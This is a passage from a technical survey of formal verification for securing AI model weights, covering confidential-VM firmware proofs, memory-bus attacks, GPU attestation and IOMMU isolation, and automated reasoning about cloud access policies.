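### VeriSMo: verified code inside the virtual machine

A virtual machine designed to be secure against its hypervisor can't use the security services a hypervisor normally provides. SEV-SNP therefore lets a small security module run inside the virtual machine, with more privileges than the machine's own operating system. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024), in *VeriSMo*, wrote such a module in Rust and proved it correct with Verus, one of the tools Amazon used for Nitro. VeriSMo can lock the operating system's kernel code against changes and keep a running record of the software loaded. It can also derive an encryption key from that record and use the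 key on the operating system's behalf without revealing it. A training job could encrypt its checkpoints this way, and a machine that had loaded different software would derive a different key.

The proof has two adversaries, the hypervisor and the operating system inside the virtual machine, and both can execute any instructions. Other virtual machines don't need separate treatment, because the hypervisor can do everything they can.

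The hypervisor makes ordinary proofs about code difficult, because it can change the state of the hardware after the module has checked it. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the proof into two layers. The upper layer is an abstract machine with memory, registers, page tables and a reverse map table. Each step is one instruction, with an effect taken from AMD's manual. The module's instructions must satisfy certain preconditions, but the adversaries' instructions need not. Suppose the adversaries take the machine from state s to state s′, and the module can read its private address a in both. Then

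read(s, a) = read(s′, a).

The second read might fail, but it can't return altered data. A companion theorem shows that anyone else who reads a location holding one of the module's secrets gets only an encrypted value.

The lower layer shows that the Rust code always satisfies the preconditions. Each page has a permission, a token that exists only in the proof and records the page's state. Code must present the token to use the page and can't copy the token, so two processors can't control the same page at once. The proof also requires that the module never branch on a secret or use one as a memory address. This rules out the pattern behind the cache attack described for seL4, but only in the module's own code.

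Verus rejected one early version of the module because a subtle flaw could expose the module's secret key to the operating system. Suppose physical page 2 holds the key, and guest page 3 belongs to the operating system. The operating system asks the module to share guest page 3 with the hypervisor, then later asks to make it private again. In between, a hostile hypervisor assigns physical page 2 to guest page 3. The module confirms that guest page 3 belongs to the operating system, accepts the page, and grants access. The operating system can now read the secret key because everything inside the virtual machine shares one memory encryption key. The hardware detects the problem only when the module next tries to use its own page.

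The solution is to erase every page after accepting it and before handing it over. A lock does not help, because the hypervisor ignores it. AMD's own security module originally lacked this erasure step. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw in May 2023, and AMD fixed it. Early versions of COCONUT, a later module that reused much of AMD's code, had the same flaw.

The proof took little effort compared with seL4's. It needs about two lines of specification and proof for each line of the module's code, not counting the abstract machine, and Verus checks everything in about six minutes on a 32-core computer. In benchmarks, the module hardly slowed the operating system. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler, Verus, the description of AMD's hardware and an already verified cryptographic library are correct. It does not cover the operating system or the training program, either of which could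 still leak the weights.

### Arm's firmware and its specification

Arm calls its protected virtual machines Realms. The hardware assigns each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory to one of four "worlds" and checks every access, including those by devices, against a table. The hypervisor runs in the normal world and can't read pages that belong to the Realm world. It can only hand over pages and request that the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small piece of firmware, use them. The RMM maintains the page tables that separate Realms from each other. Leaving this job to firmware keeps the hardware simple, but any serious mistake in the firmware could expose every Realm on the computer.

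Li, Li and colleagues (2022) worked with engineers at Arm to verify a prototype of this firmware in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*. The RMM has about 3,500 lines of code, and the monitor that switches between worlds has about 800. The proof covers all of this code except about 600 lines used at startup, and it accounts for multiple processors and Arm's reordering of memory operations. It does not cover the cryptographic library used for attestation. The adversary may control the hypervisor, other Realms and devices that access memory directly, but the proof excludes side channels and physical attacks.

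Ordinary noninterference was too strict for this design. In the notation used earlier, integrity requires A(s′) = A(s) whenever another party takes a step. A hypervisor that reclaims one of A's pages violates this equation, but CCA deliberately allows this. Li and colleagues therefore required only that a Realm never observe a change it did not make. If the Realm accesses a reclaimed page, the access fails.

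To prove this, they defined an ideal machine in which each Realm has physically separate memory and registers. Information can pass between a Realm and the rest of the system only as six declassification rules allow. One rule releases the seven registers that a Realm uses to send a request to the hypervisor. The proof shows that the real firmware simulates this ideal machine, so each access returns the same data in both. To learn what the theorem guarantees, a reviewer needs to read only the ideal machine's definition, which is about 200 of the proof's 20,600 lines.

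The verification revealed several bugs. When the firmware returned control to the hypervisor, it failed to clear some registers, which could still contain a Realm's data. Proofs about the C code alone would have missed this bug, because C does not specify which registers a compiler uses. Another bug let the hypervisor create two pages for the same address in a Realm and swap them, which would change the data the Realm read there. A third bug appeared only when the processor reordered two memory operations.

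No CCA hardware existed at the time, so the researchers ran the firmware on a simulator and estimated its speed on an older Arm board. Most applications ran less than 8% slower than on ordinary KVM, and the worst was 18% slower. In 2025, Rezabek and colleagues still knew of no CCA hardware on general sale.

Arm has also verified the specification itself. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) describes how engineers translated the specification by hand into HOL4, a proof assistant, and looked for missing or contradictory conditions. They proved, among other things, that each page of a Realm's private data appears at only one of the Realm's protected addresses and that only the page's owner can access it. They then checked the C code against the specification with CBMC, a bounded model checker.

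In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues checked the same code with another tool, ESBMC, and found 23 violations that CBMC had not reported. Most were still unconfirmed, so some may not be bugs in the firmware. Wu and colleagues traced one discrepancy to how CBMC converted a memory address to a number, and a CBMC developer confirmed the mistake. A report of "no violations" therefore depends on how the checker models memory.

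The firmware has changed since the 2022 Coq proof. Vafeiadi Bila lists 19 new commands for assigning devices to a Realm and 9 for dividing a Realm into isolated parts. The release notes in *Realm Management Monitor* mention CBMC checks for the second group, but the Coq proof covers neither group. According to Columbia Engineering, the researchers are working on ways to verify updates more quickly. The device commands matter for AI because, as *RealmEye* (2026) notes, AI workloads increasingly depend on accelerators that CCA does not natively cover.

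### AMD SEV as an abstract model

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, June 2026) models AMD's design using the company's public specifications and reference implementations. Das works at AMD. The model contains no production code. It is about 1,200 lines of Rosette, a language that can run a program on unknown inputs and use an SMT solver to check whether any of them violates a property. It has tables for encryption keys, page ownership and the state of each virtual machine, and it includes the commands for launching, migrating and shutting down a machine.

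The solver confirmed 14 confidentiality properties and 7 integrity properties in about half a minute. One is that nobody can inject secrets into a virtual machine before attestation is complete, and another is that a virtual machine can't skip a stage of its launch. The five-step key release depends on both.

The hypervisor in this model may start, pause and stop virtual machines and run arbitrary instructions, but the model assumes that the hardware prevents it from changing a virtual machine's private state directly. The checks therefore provide little evidence that real hardware enforces this protection. In one published example, the program assigns a page to guest number 42 and uses the solver to check whether a guest with any other number could own it. The answer is no, because of how the model's table works. The result would be the same even if a real chip failed to consult its table.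 The model also contains no firmware code, so it could not reveal a mistake like the uncleared registers in Arm's prototype.

Weerasena and colleagues also assume that a "trusted cloud provider" has set up the platform correctly, reasoning that setup is rare. This assumption is awkward in a threat model that distrusts the provider's hypervisor.

One of the two availability properties failed, as expected. The hypervisor can always regain control from a virtual machine, but nothing guarantees that the virtual machine will ever run again. If the machines in a training job have to wait for one another, a hostile hypervisor could stall the whole job by pausing one of them, though this would not reveal the weights.

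| Work | What was verified | Adversary | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo | Rust code, against a model of AMD's hardware | Hypervisor and the guest's operating system | Physical attacks, compiler, software in the guest |
| Li and colleagues | Prototype C and assembly firmware | Hypervisor, other Realms and devices | Physical attacks, side channels, startup code, later features |
| Arm's own checks | Specification in HOL4, C code with CBMC | Host software issuing commands to the RMM | Executions beyond CBMC's bounds, errors in the checker |
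| Weerasena and colleagues | Abstract model of SEV | Hypervisor with limits set by the model | Firmware, circuits, platform setup |

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, several research teams attacked the wires between the processor and its memory. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. BadRAM, an attack disclosed in late 2024, had already broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

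The Battering RAM attack works on servers with the older DDR4 memory and uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, KU Leuven reports. It affects AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects parts of programs instead of whole virtual machines. The device behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the startup checks, and later redirects memory accesses (The Hacker News, 2025). This defeats an assumption behind the reverse map table, that a request for a physical page reaches that page. VeriSMo's model includes the same assumption. The table may correctly list page 7 as belonging to A, but with a malicious interposer, a read of page 7 can succeed and still return the wrong data, which the equation read(s, a) = read(s′, a) is supposed to rule out.

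TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The parts for its interposer cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attack works against Intel TDX and against SEV-SNP, even with AMD's newer protection for encrypted data turned on. It also undermines GPU attestation, which relies on a confidential virtual machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, were specific to third-generation Xeon platforms, according to the same announcement.

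TEE.fail only observes memory traffic and doesn't alter it. The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. If a secret has only a few possible values, an observer on the bus may be able to work out which one is stored. TEE.fail recovered private signing keys from well-designed cryptographic software this way. VeriSMo's theorem guarantees that an outsider sees only encrypted data, and assumes that encryption is enough to protect it.

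The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). If that means the host's kernel, the kernel requirement is a small obstacle here, since confidential virtual machines are meant to protect customers from a compromised host.

A physical attack on one server can undermine attestation for others. Rezabek and colleagues note that recent physical attacks have extracted the keys that Intel chips use to sign SGX attestations, and that this also affects TDX. Someone with such a key can sign a report about a virtual machine that does not exist. A key server that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip might then release the checkpoint key to a thief, even if nobody has tampered with the servers in the company's data center.

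Neither manufacturer changed its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, and Intel gave the same reason. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which The Hacker News describes as likely to be expensive. It also reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail in a real attack.

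The theorems still hold, because VeriSMo and the Arm proof both explicitly exclude physical attacks. They cover attacks by the operator's hypervisor and by administrators who log in remotely, but the customer must still trust any technician who can open a server. The equipment for a physical attack costs $1,000, which is unlikely to deter someone who wants to steal the weights of a leading AI model.

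### Attesting the data center as well as the chip

An attestation report identifies a genuine chip and the software on it but gives no evidence of where the chip is. A customer who trusts the guards and locked racks of a large cloud provider can't tell from the report whether the virtual machine is running there or somewhere without those protections. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance to provide evidence of the location.

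Their design adds a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records and signs hashes of the software a computer starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own servers. The chip's report and the TPM's record both contain measurements of the same virtual machine, so a verifier can check that they match. The protocol must also ensure that both came from the same physical computer. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine TPM record from a rented cloud server with a genuine chip report from a machine at home. Rezabek and colleagues give a proof that their protocol prevents this even if the host software is malicious, and they built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements that the method needs.

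The proposal brings back some of the trust that confidential virtual machines were meant to remove. It treats the data center as a disinterested third party, on the argument that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for the company, but less so for an employee bribed by a rival company or a foreign government. If the link to the TPM fails, the customer still has the ordinary attestation.

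A company that owns its data center could take a simpler approach and have its key server accept only the processors that its own staff had installed, since Intel's reports include an identifier unique to each processor. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. This would not stop an employee from attaching an interposer to an accepted server, so the company would still need locks, cameras and rules about who may open a rack.

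## GPUs and the links between them

Locks and cameras don't protect a server's memory from its GPUs, which read and write that memory as part of their normal work. A GPU also runs unpublished firmware and exchanges data with other GPUs over links that the CPU's page tables do not control. Most of the proofs described so far leave such devices out or assume that they behave correctly. Researchers and manufacturers have applied formal methods to a few small parts of the problem, including the protocol by which a GPU identifies itself and some of the code that implements it.

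### How an IOMMU confines a device

A GPU uses direct memory access (DMA). Its driver gives it a command such as "copy 4,096 bytes from this address to that one", and the GPU carries it out without involving the processor. Page tables like those in the toy example apply only to instructions that run on the processor, so they do not restrict this copy.

Suppose the hypervisor assigns a GPU to sandbox A, which is testing GPU code the model wrote. A is allowed to use memory pages 0 and 1, and page 2 holds the key to the checkpoint store. If the computer has no IOMMU, A's driver can make the GPU copy page 2 into page 1. A can then read the key from page 1, so noninterference fails even though A's page table is correct.

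An IOMMU prevents this by translating the addresses that devices use, much as the processor's own translation unit does for programs, according to Lenovo Press' *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel*. For A's GPU, the table should contain two entries:

| GPU's address | Correct table | Table with one wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | page 0 | page 0 |
| 1 | page 1 | page 2 |
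| Any other | access fails | access fails |

With the wrong entry in the IOMMU's table, the GPU can read the key and pass it to A. If the entry also permits writing, A can replace the key. A proof of isolation therefore has to include the GPU's reads and writes among the system's possible steps and check the IOMMU's table against the same policy as the page tables.

The two kinds of table also have to change together. When the hypervisor takes page 1 away from A, it must remove the page from both and clear any stored copies of the old translations. Even a single update can go wrong if the hardware reads an entry halfway through, because it might combine old settings with new ones. *Making the NOVA Microhypervisor fit for thousands of Devices and Interrupts* (Steinberg, 2026) describes this problem on Arm, where the entry that configures a device is 512 bits long and software can't write it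 all at once. NOVA, a small hypervisor that Steinberg maintains, first claims the entry while its "valid" bit is off, then makes the new contents visible to the hardware, and only then turns the bit on. To remove a device, it turns the bit off and discards the stored translations before releasing the entry.

The software also needs a record of which IOMMU controls which device. On x86 servers, the firmware supplies this in tables, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *x86 IOMMU Support*. A proof about the IOMMU code would have to assume that these tables are right. It would also have to assume that the server's PCI switches are configured to prevent traffic from bypassing the IOMMU, since two devices below the same switch may otherwise be able to exchange data directly.

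An IOMMU limits which parts of the computer's memory a GPU can access. It does not control what happens to data inside the GPU, where the GPU's own firmware and page tables keep programs apart.

### NOVA's proofs and its device code

In June 2026 BlueRock Security, the company behind NOVA, released a version that uses the IOMMU on AMD servers. This version can stop a device assigned to one virtual machine from reaching another virtual machine's memory, with separate permissions for each device and page, according to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*. BlueRock is promoting NOVA for servers that run several customers' AI workloads, although the project is still experimental.

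NOVA also has a formal specification and a growing set of public proofs. *A Formal Specification of the NOVA Microhypervisor's ABI* (Dang, Swasey and colleagues) describes ordinary programs by the steps they can take and the hypervisor's own state in separation logic. The proofs are written in Rocq and use Iris, a framework for concurrent programs. AWS used both separation logic and Iris for the Nitro Isolation Engine. *Specifying and Verifying the NOVA Microhypervisor in Concurrent Separation Logic* (Dang and Malecha) reports that this approach made it possible to verify, one module at a time, intricate algorithms in which several cores work on the same data.

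The proofs probably did not cover the AMD device code when BlueRock released it. Steinberg's slides, from a conference early in 2026, state that the public proofs focus on C++ code shared by all processor types, whereas IOMMU code differs between AMD, Intel and Arm. The slides list verifying memory spaces as the next task, including how the hypervisor interacts with address-translation hardware and how processors reorder memory operations. NOVA confines a device by assigning it to a memory space, so a proof of device isolation would depend on that work. Help Net Security mentions the proofs but does not report that they cover the new feature.

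NOVA's design may make such a proof easier to write. A recent version represents each device as an object, and a program needs a capability for that object to assign the device to a memory space. A policy could then treat the right to use a GPU like the right to use a page. But in a talk abstract for the Boot Security Mastery Conference, Steinberg (2026) lists hostile firmware and processor side channels among the attacks that need other defences. Even a correct IOMMU table can't stop a GPU with malicious firmware from misusing the memory it is allowed to reach.

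### Authenticating a GPU

A server should not send model weights to a device before checking that it is a genuine GPU running approved firmware. GPUs provide this evidence through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard published by DMTF, an association of hardware companies. A typical exchange has five stages:

1. The host and the device agree on a version of the protocol and on which cryptographic algorithms to use.
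2. The device sends certificates that link its public key to its manufacturer.
3. The host sends a random challenge, and the device signs it to show that it has the matching private key.
4. The device reports hashes of its firmware and settings.
5. The two sides agree on secret keys and open an encrypted session.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that on Nvidia's H100, software in the confidential virtual machine compares 64 measurements with reference values downloaded from Nvidia. If they match, the customer knows that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia released, but the match is no evidence that the firmware is correct. The customer can build its own boot image from source and compute the expected hash, but it can't do this for Nvidia's firmware, which is closed.

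*Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, presents the first formal models of the protocol's three modes, based on version 1.2.1. One mode lets a device identify itself, and the other two set up an encrypted session, either with certificates or with a secret key that both sides already have. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, a later paper by the same researchers, models the modes together in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks by someone who controls every message. Tamarin treats the cryptography as unbreakable.

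The search showed that an attacker could mix the two session modes. When a device requires the host to identify itself with a certificate, the host's signature comes in the last message. An attacker could start a session in this mode and finish with the last message of the shared-key mode, which has no signature. The device would then accept the session without proof of who was at the other end. Each message was valid in its own mode, so a model of either mode alone would have missed the attack. In the repaired protocol, the device rejects a closing message that does not match the opening one. Cremers and colleagues proved that this version authenticates both sides, and DMTF adopted the change.

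The attack deceived a device about its host's identity, but a company loading weights onto GPUs faces a greater risk from a fake GPU. The proof is still useful to that company because it covers authentication in both directions. However, it applies only to the repaired version 1.2, and products use other versions. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is at version 1.4, while NVIDIA's documentation (2025), updated that December, specifies version 1.1 for collecting measurements from its network devices.

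A proof about the protocol also does not cover the code that implements it. In *lib: Rust implementation of SPDM*, a proposal to add the protocol to Linux, Francis notes that the specification for version 1.2.1 is almost 200 pages long and that the host has to process all the protocol's messages before it has any reason to trust the device. Any of those messages may therefore be malicious.

### Nvidia's use of a provable language

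Nvidia has dealt with part of this problem by writing some of its firmware in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. It began investigating the language for its most sensitive firmware in 2018, according to *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020). One result was a partial implementation of SPDM 1.1, developed with AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools.

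AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) explains the method with a simple message format. The first byte is a tag. If the tag is 1, a two-byte length and that many bytes of data follow, and if it is 3, the message ends there. If an attacker sends a message with a stated length of 500 but only 20 bytes of data, a program that doesn't check the length might copy 500 bytes and send back 480 bytes of adjacent memory, which could include a key. To prevent such mistakes, the engineers describe each format in a special language, and a tool generates SPARK code from the description. A second tool proves that the code never reads outside a message, accesses a missing field or causes a numeric overflow.

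The engineers wrote about 3,000 lines of message descriptions, from which the tool generated 135,000 lines of SPARK. The compiled protocol code is under 35 kilobytes. The proof covers memory safety, the absence of other run-time errors, and specific functional properties of several critical components. It does not show that the protocol is secure, because a device could read every message without a run-time error and still accept the wrong closing message, as in the attack on version 1.2.

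This code is a very small part of a GPU's firmware. The blog post *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (threedots.ovh, 2021) reports that the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip, was a 34-megabyte file in 2021. The file was roughly 1,000 times the size of the SPDM code, but it served several generations of GPU, so the comparison is only approximate. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) reports that an Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 small control processors and that the company uses SPARK for selected modules on them. When a SPARK module calls C code, the tools prove that the call satisfies the C code's preconditions. They can't prove anything about what the C code returns, so engineers test that instead. Nvidia has also written a separation kernel for these processors but apparently has not published a proof of it.

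Hardware flaws can also undermine the proved modules. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) reports that two security researchers attacked Nvidia firmware written in SPARK and found a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set it ran on. The proofs covered the source code and relied on the instruction set being sound.

### What outsiders could establish about confidential GPUs

Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine to include a GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the hypervisor can read. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it in the buffer, and the receiver checks it and decrypts it if necessary. Inside the GPU, the data stays in a protected region of memory that the host can't access. Each channel keeps a counter that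 changes with every encrypted transfer, so if the hypervisor resends an old message, the message will fail the check.

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to find out how well this design works in practice. Nvidia publishes some of the driver code, but not the firmware or the CUDA software through which programs use the GPU. The researchers modified the open drivers to record what the drivers sent, replaced a cryptographic library with a version that logged each call, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They tested a single H100 with an AMD processor.

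They reconstructed much of the startup process and listed all 44 keys that the virtual machine and GPU derive from their SPDM session. Some basic facts remained uncertain. For example, an Nvidia talk attributes attestation to one security processor on the chip, while the patents attribute it to another.

They also measured how much of the GPU's control interface the host can still read. Their program scanned a 16-megabyte address range four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads. About 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, compared with only 1,042 reads with it on. The mode therefore hides most of the interface, but the researchers could not determine what all the remaining fields do, because Nvidia does not document them. A zero may mean either that a field is blocked or that nothing is there.

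The researchers then examined six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What a hostile host could do |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Read the unencrypted queue information, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Estimate the size of a transfer from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | See when the GPU reports a fault |
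| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Read or change some queue information, though signatures should stop altered commands |
| Erasing of freed GPU memory | Watch the erasures and tamper with the signals that report completion |
| CUDA, which carries weights, training data and programs | Unknown |

The researchers did not demonstrate the theft of a model. They reported their findings to Nvidia, and later software may behave differently. But they could not assess the route that matters most to an AI developer, because CUDA's code is closed. They identified the keys that CUDA requests and could only infer from them how it protects the weights.

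Encrypting the contents of a transfer is not enough for noninterference, because the host can still tell a large transfer from a small one by timing it. Either Nvidia would have to hide transfer sizes, queue positions and completion signals, or a theorem about this mode would have to list them as permitted releases, which would leave the host with a detailed record of what a training job was doing.

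### Partitions and links between GPUs

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets an operator divide one GPU among several users. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on MIG's isolation by researchers who had worked out how the GPU stores address translations. A training company can mostly avoid this risk by giving each job whole GPUs. The risk would be harder to avoid for a fleet of sandboxes that each need a GPU for a few seconds.

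Large models also need many GPUs to work together. Within a server, Nvidia GPUs exchange data through specialised switches over a fast connection called NVLink. This traffic does not pass through the processor, so the processor's page tables and IOMMU cannot check it. On the H100, the traffic is also unencrypted, a choice Nvidia made for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. A mode called Protected PCIe lets one confidential virtual machine use several H100s, but it encrypts only the connections between the processor and the GPUs. Anyone who can intercept traffic at the switches may therefore be able to read or change what the GPUs send each other.

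Between servers, network cards use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving either processor in each transfer. The receiving card accepts or rejects each request based on permissions that software set earlier. The receiving server's IOMMU can limit which memory the card may reach, but it can't distinguish requests by the remote machine that sent them. If the card may write to both A's and B's memory, only the card's checks keep a request meant for A out of B's pages.

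No public proof seems to cover GPU partitioning, a GPU's entire firmware or the links between GPUs. Outsiders would struggle to produce one. They lack the source code for Nvidia's GPU firmware and a description of what many of the GPUs' control registers do, so they could not write an accurate formal model. Researchers could verify Arm's confidential-computing firmware because Arm's engineers took part and gave them the code. Nvidia could write an accurate model of its own GPUs, and its work with SPARK suggests that it has some of the necessary expertise.

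### Confidential computing for large training runs

In May 2026 two nonprofit organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop on verifying AI development. Its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training or for serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A trillion-weight model that takes up 2 terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes each, and training needs much more memory for intermediate results. Protecting the connection to a single GPU is therefore of little use for models this large.

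Confidential mode slows inference moderately when a model fits on one GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two small models and found that users waited about 21% longer for answers from Mistral-7B and 27 to 30% longer for answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures do not carry over to training, because GPUs that train a model together have to combine their results at every step. This can mean exchanging about as many numbers as the model has weights, whereas a GPU that answers questions receives short prompts and returns short answers. To protect the training traffic between H100s, the operator has to send it encrypted through the host instead of over NVLink (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025), which gives up the fast connection that makes training on many GPUs practical.

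Nvidia designed its next generation, Blackwell, to remove some of these limits. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100 adds encryption for NVLink and for the GPU's own memory, but in September 2025 no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode, so the performance overhead could not easily be measured. Another feature, Trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly. The connection's hardware would encrypt the data, so software would no longer have to copy everything through a staging buffer. The processor, the GPU and the operating system must all support this. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the connection and authenticating devices in version 6.19, in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's driver at the time still used staging buffers on both generations.

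Trusted I/O would also change what a proof has to cover. With a staging buffer, a faulty GPU can damage or leak only the data that the virtual machine sends it. Once a GPU can read private memory directly, its firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base for all the memory the GPU can reach, and the IOMMU's table again determines how much it can reach.

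## Access policies and network rules: proving the configuration

A checkpoint store's access policy, like an IOMMU's table, can be wrong even if everything that enforces it is correct. If the policy grants access to the wrong account, anyone using that account can download the weights with an ordinary request, even if the cluster's hypervisor is fully verified.

Cloud companies have built tools that prove properties of the configuration itself. Some analyse access policies, which specify who may read or change a file. Others analyse the routing and firewall rules that determine which machines can connect. The proofs run automatically, usually in seconds or less, so a company can repeat them whenever the configuration changes.

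### From a policy to a formula

Amazon's tool for access policies is called Zelkova. As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, an AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement either allows or denies something. It lists identities, actions and resources, and it may add conditions, such as which network the request comes from. AWS grants a request only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements, the policy is the formula

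(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …).

To ask a question about a policy X, the user writes a second policy, Y, that allows everything acceptable. Zelkova then uses SMT solvers to check whether X ⇒ Y holds for every possible request. A solver does this by searching for a request that satisfies

X ∧ ¬Y,

which would be a request that the real policy allows and the acceptable one does not. If no such request exists, X grants nothing beyond Y.

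### A flawed deny rule

Suppose the checkpoint store has this policy:

| Effect | Identity | Action | Resource | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | any | read | checkpoints/* | none |
| Deny | any | read | checkpoints/* | the identity is neither training nor gate; the request comes from outside the cluster's network |

The deny rule was meant to block any request that comes from outside the cluster or from an identity other than training and the release gate. But a statement applies only if all its conditions hold, so the rule blocks only requests that meet both conditions.

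Let p be the identity, a the action, r the file and n the network. The allow statement is

A = (a = read) ∧ (r matches checkpoints/*),

and after simplification the whole policy is

X = A ∧ (p = training ∨ p = gate ∨ n = cluster).

The company wants to know whether any identity outside training and the release gate can read a checkpoint. The acceptable policy lets those two identities read and ignores all other actions:

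Y = (a ≠ read) ∨ (p = training) ∨ (p = gate).

The solver now looks for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, which simplifies to

A ∧ (p ≠ training) ∧ (p ≠ gate) ∧ (n = cluster).

One solution is p = sandbox, a = read, r = checkpoints/run-42, n = cluster. This counterexample shows that a sandbox, which always runs inside the cluster, can read every checkpoint by sending its requests from there.

To fix the policy, the author can split the deny rule into two statements with one condition each. The policy then becomes

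X = A ∧ (p = training ∨ p = gate) ∧ (n = cluster),

and X ∧ ¬Y has no solution, because p would have to be one of the two names and also neither of them. The result covers every identity, including any that somebody creates next year. A tester would have found the original flaw only by trying a sandbox identity from inside the cluster.

The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only the outcome of a comparison. Backes and colleagues planned to show users the offending request as well, which makes a mistake like this much easier to understand.

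Missing information can also defeat a policy. In one example, a message queue is supposed to accept messages from a single source, but the policy uses an operator that means "if the request states a source, it must be this one", so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. A simple check for suspicious text could easily miss this, because the policy names one permitted source.

### Speed, and choosing the question

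Wildcards can make these questions very hard for a solver. Two standard solvers could not determine whether any text matches the pattern ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b, where \* stands for any characters. No text does, because the second pattern is the same as the first except that it requires one fewer b. Amazon therefore wrote a third solver for such patterns. Zelkova runs all three at once and uses the first answer. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle, and a company should treat that result as a failed check.

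AWS also uses Zelkova to answer ready-made questions, such as whether a storage bucket is public, but someone has to define "public". D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy just below the threshold would pass that part of the check and could still admit strangers.

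*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes another approach, in which AWS's IAM Access Analyzer turns a policy into a short list of statements about who has access. An engineer reading the list might notice the sandbox without having thought to ask about it.

Other companies can build similar tools. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe one that their company uses to show that its own staff can't reach customers' data. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk whose speakers built a simplified Zelkova, argues that the tool's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem. A careful reader could find the mistake in the two-line policy above, but finding mistakes gets much harder when access depends on several policies that different people wrote.

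### Policies that interact

Suppose the checkpoint store belongs to one AWS account and the training system to another. The store's policy lets the training account read checkpoints without naming any identity in that account. The training account's administrator then gives the sandbox identity a policy that lets it read the store. AWS will now grant the sandbox's requests, although nobody has changed the store's policy.

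Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) show in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* why checking the two policies separately can't predict this. Zelkova would find that the sandbox identity's own policy allows the request and that the store's policy does not. It would find the same if the store's policy were empty, but AWS would then refuse the request. Since the same pair of answers can accompany different outcomes, no rule for combining the answers can be right in both cases.

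Their model represents the delegation explicitly by asking about the store's policy twice. Leaving out explicit denials, AWS grants the request if

the sandbox's policy allows the sandbox ∧ (the store's policy allows the sandbox ∨ the store's policy allows the account).

Barnett and colleagues tested the full model on about 1,500 generated combinations of policies and requests, and it agreed on all of them with AWS's authorization engine, the program that grants or refuses requests. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and the tests revealed two cases that the documentation did not capture. AWS has since changed the documentation. Anyone who had built a formal model from the older text could have proved theorems about rules that AWS did not apply.

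One Amazon security tool uses the model to find every identity that can reach certain sensitive customer data. Another checks proposed changes to company-wide policies before they take effect. In 2025 the model was available only inside AWS, where it handled about two million requests a week.

### Proving the engine that applies the policies

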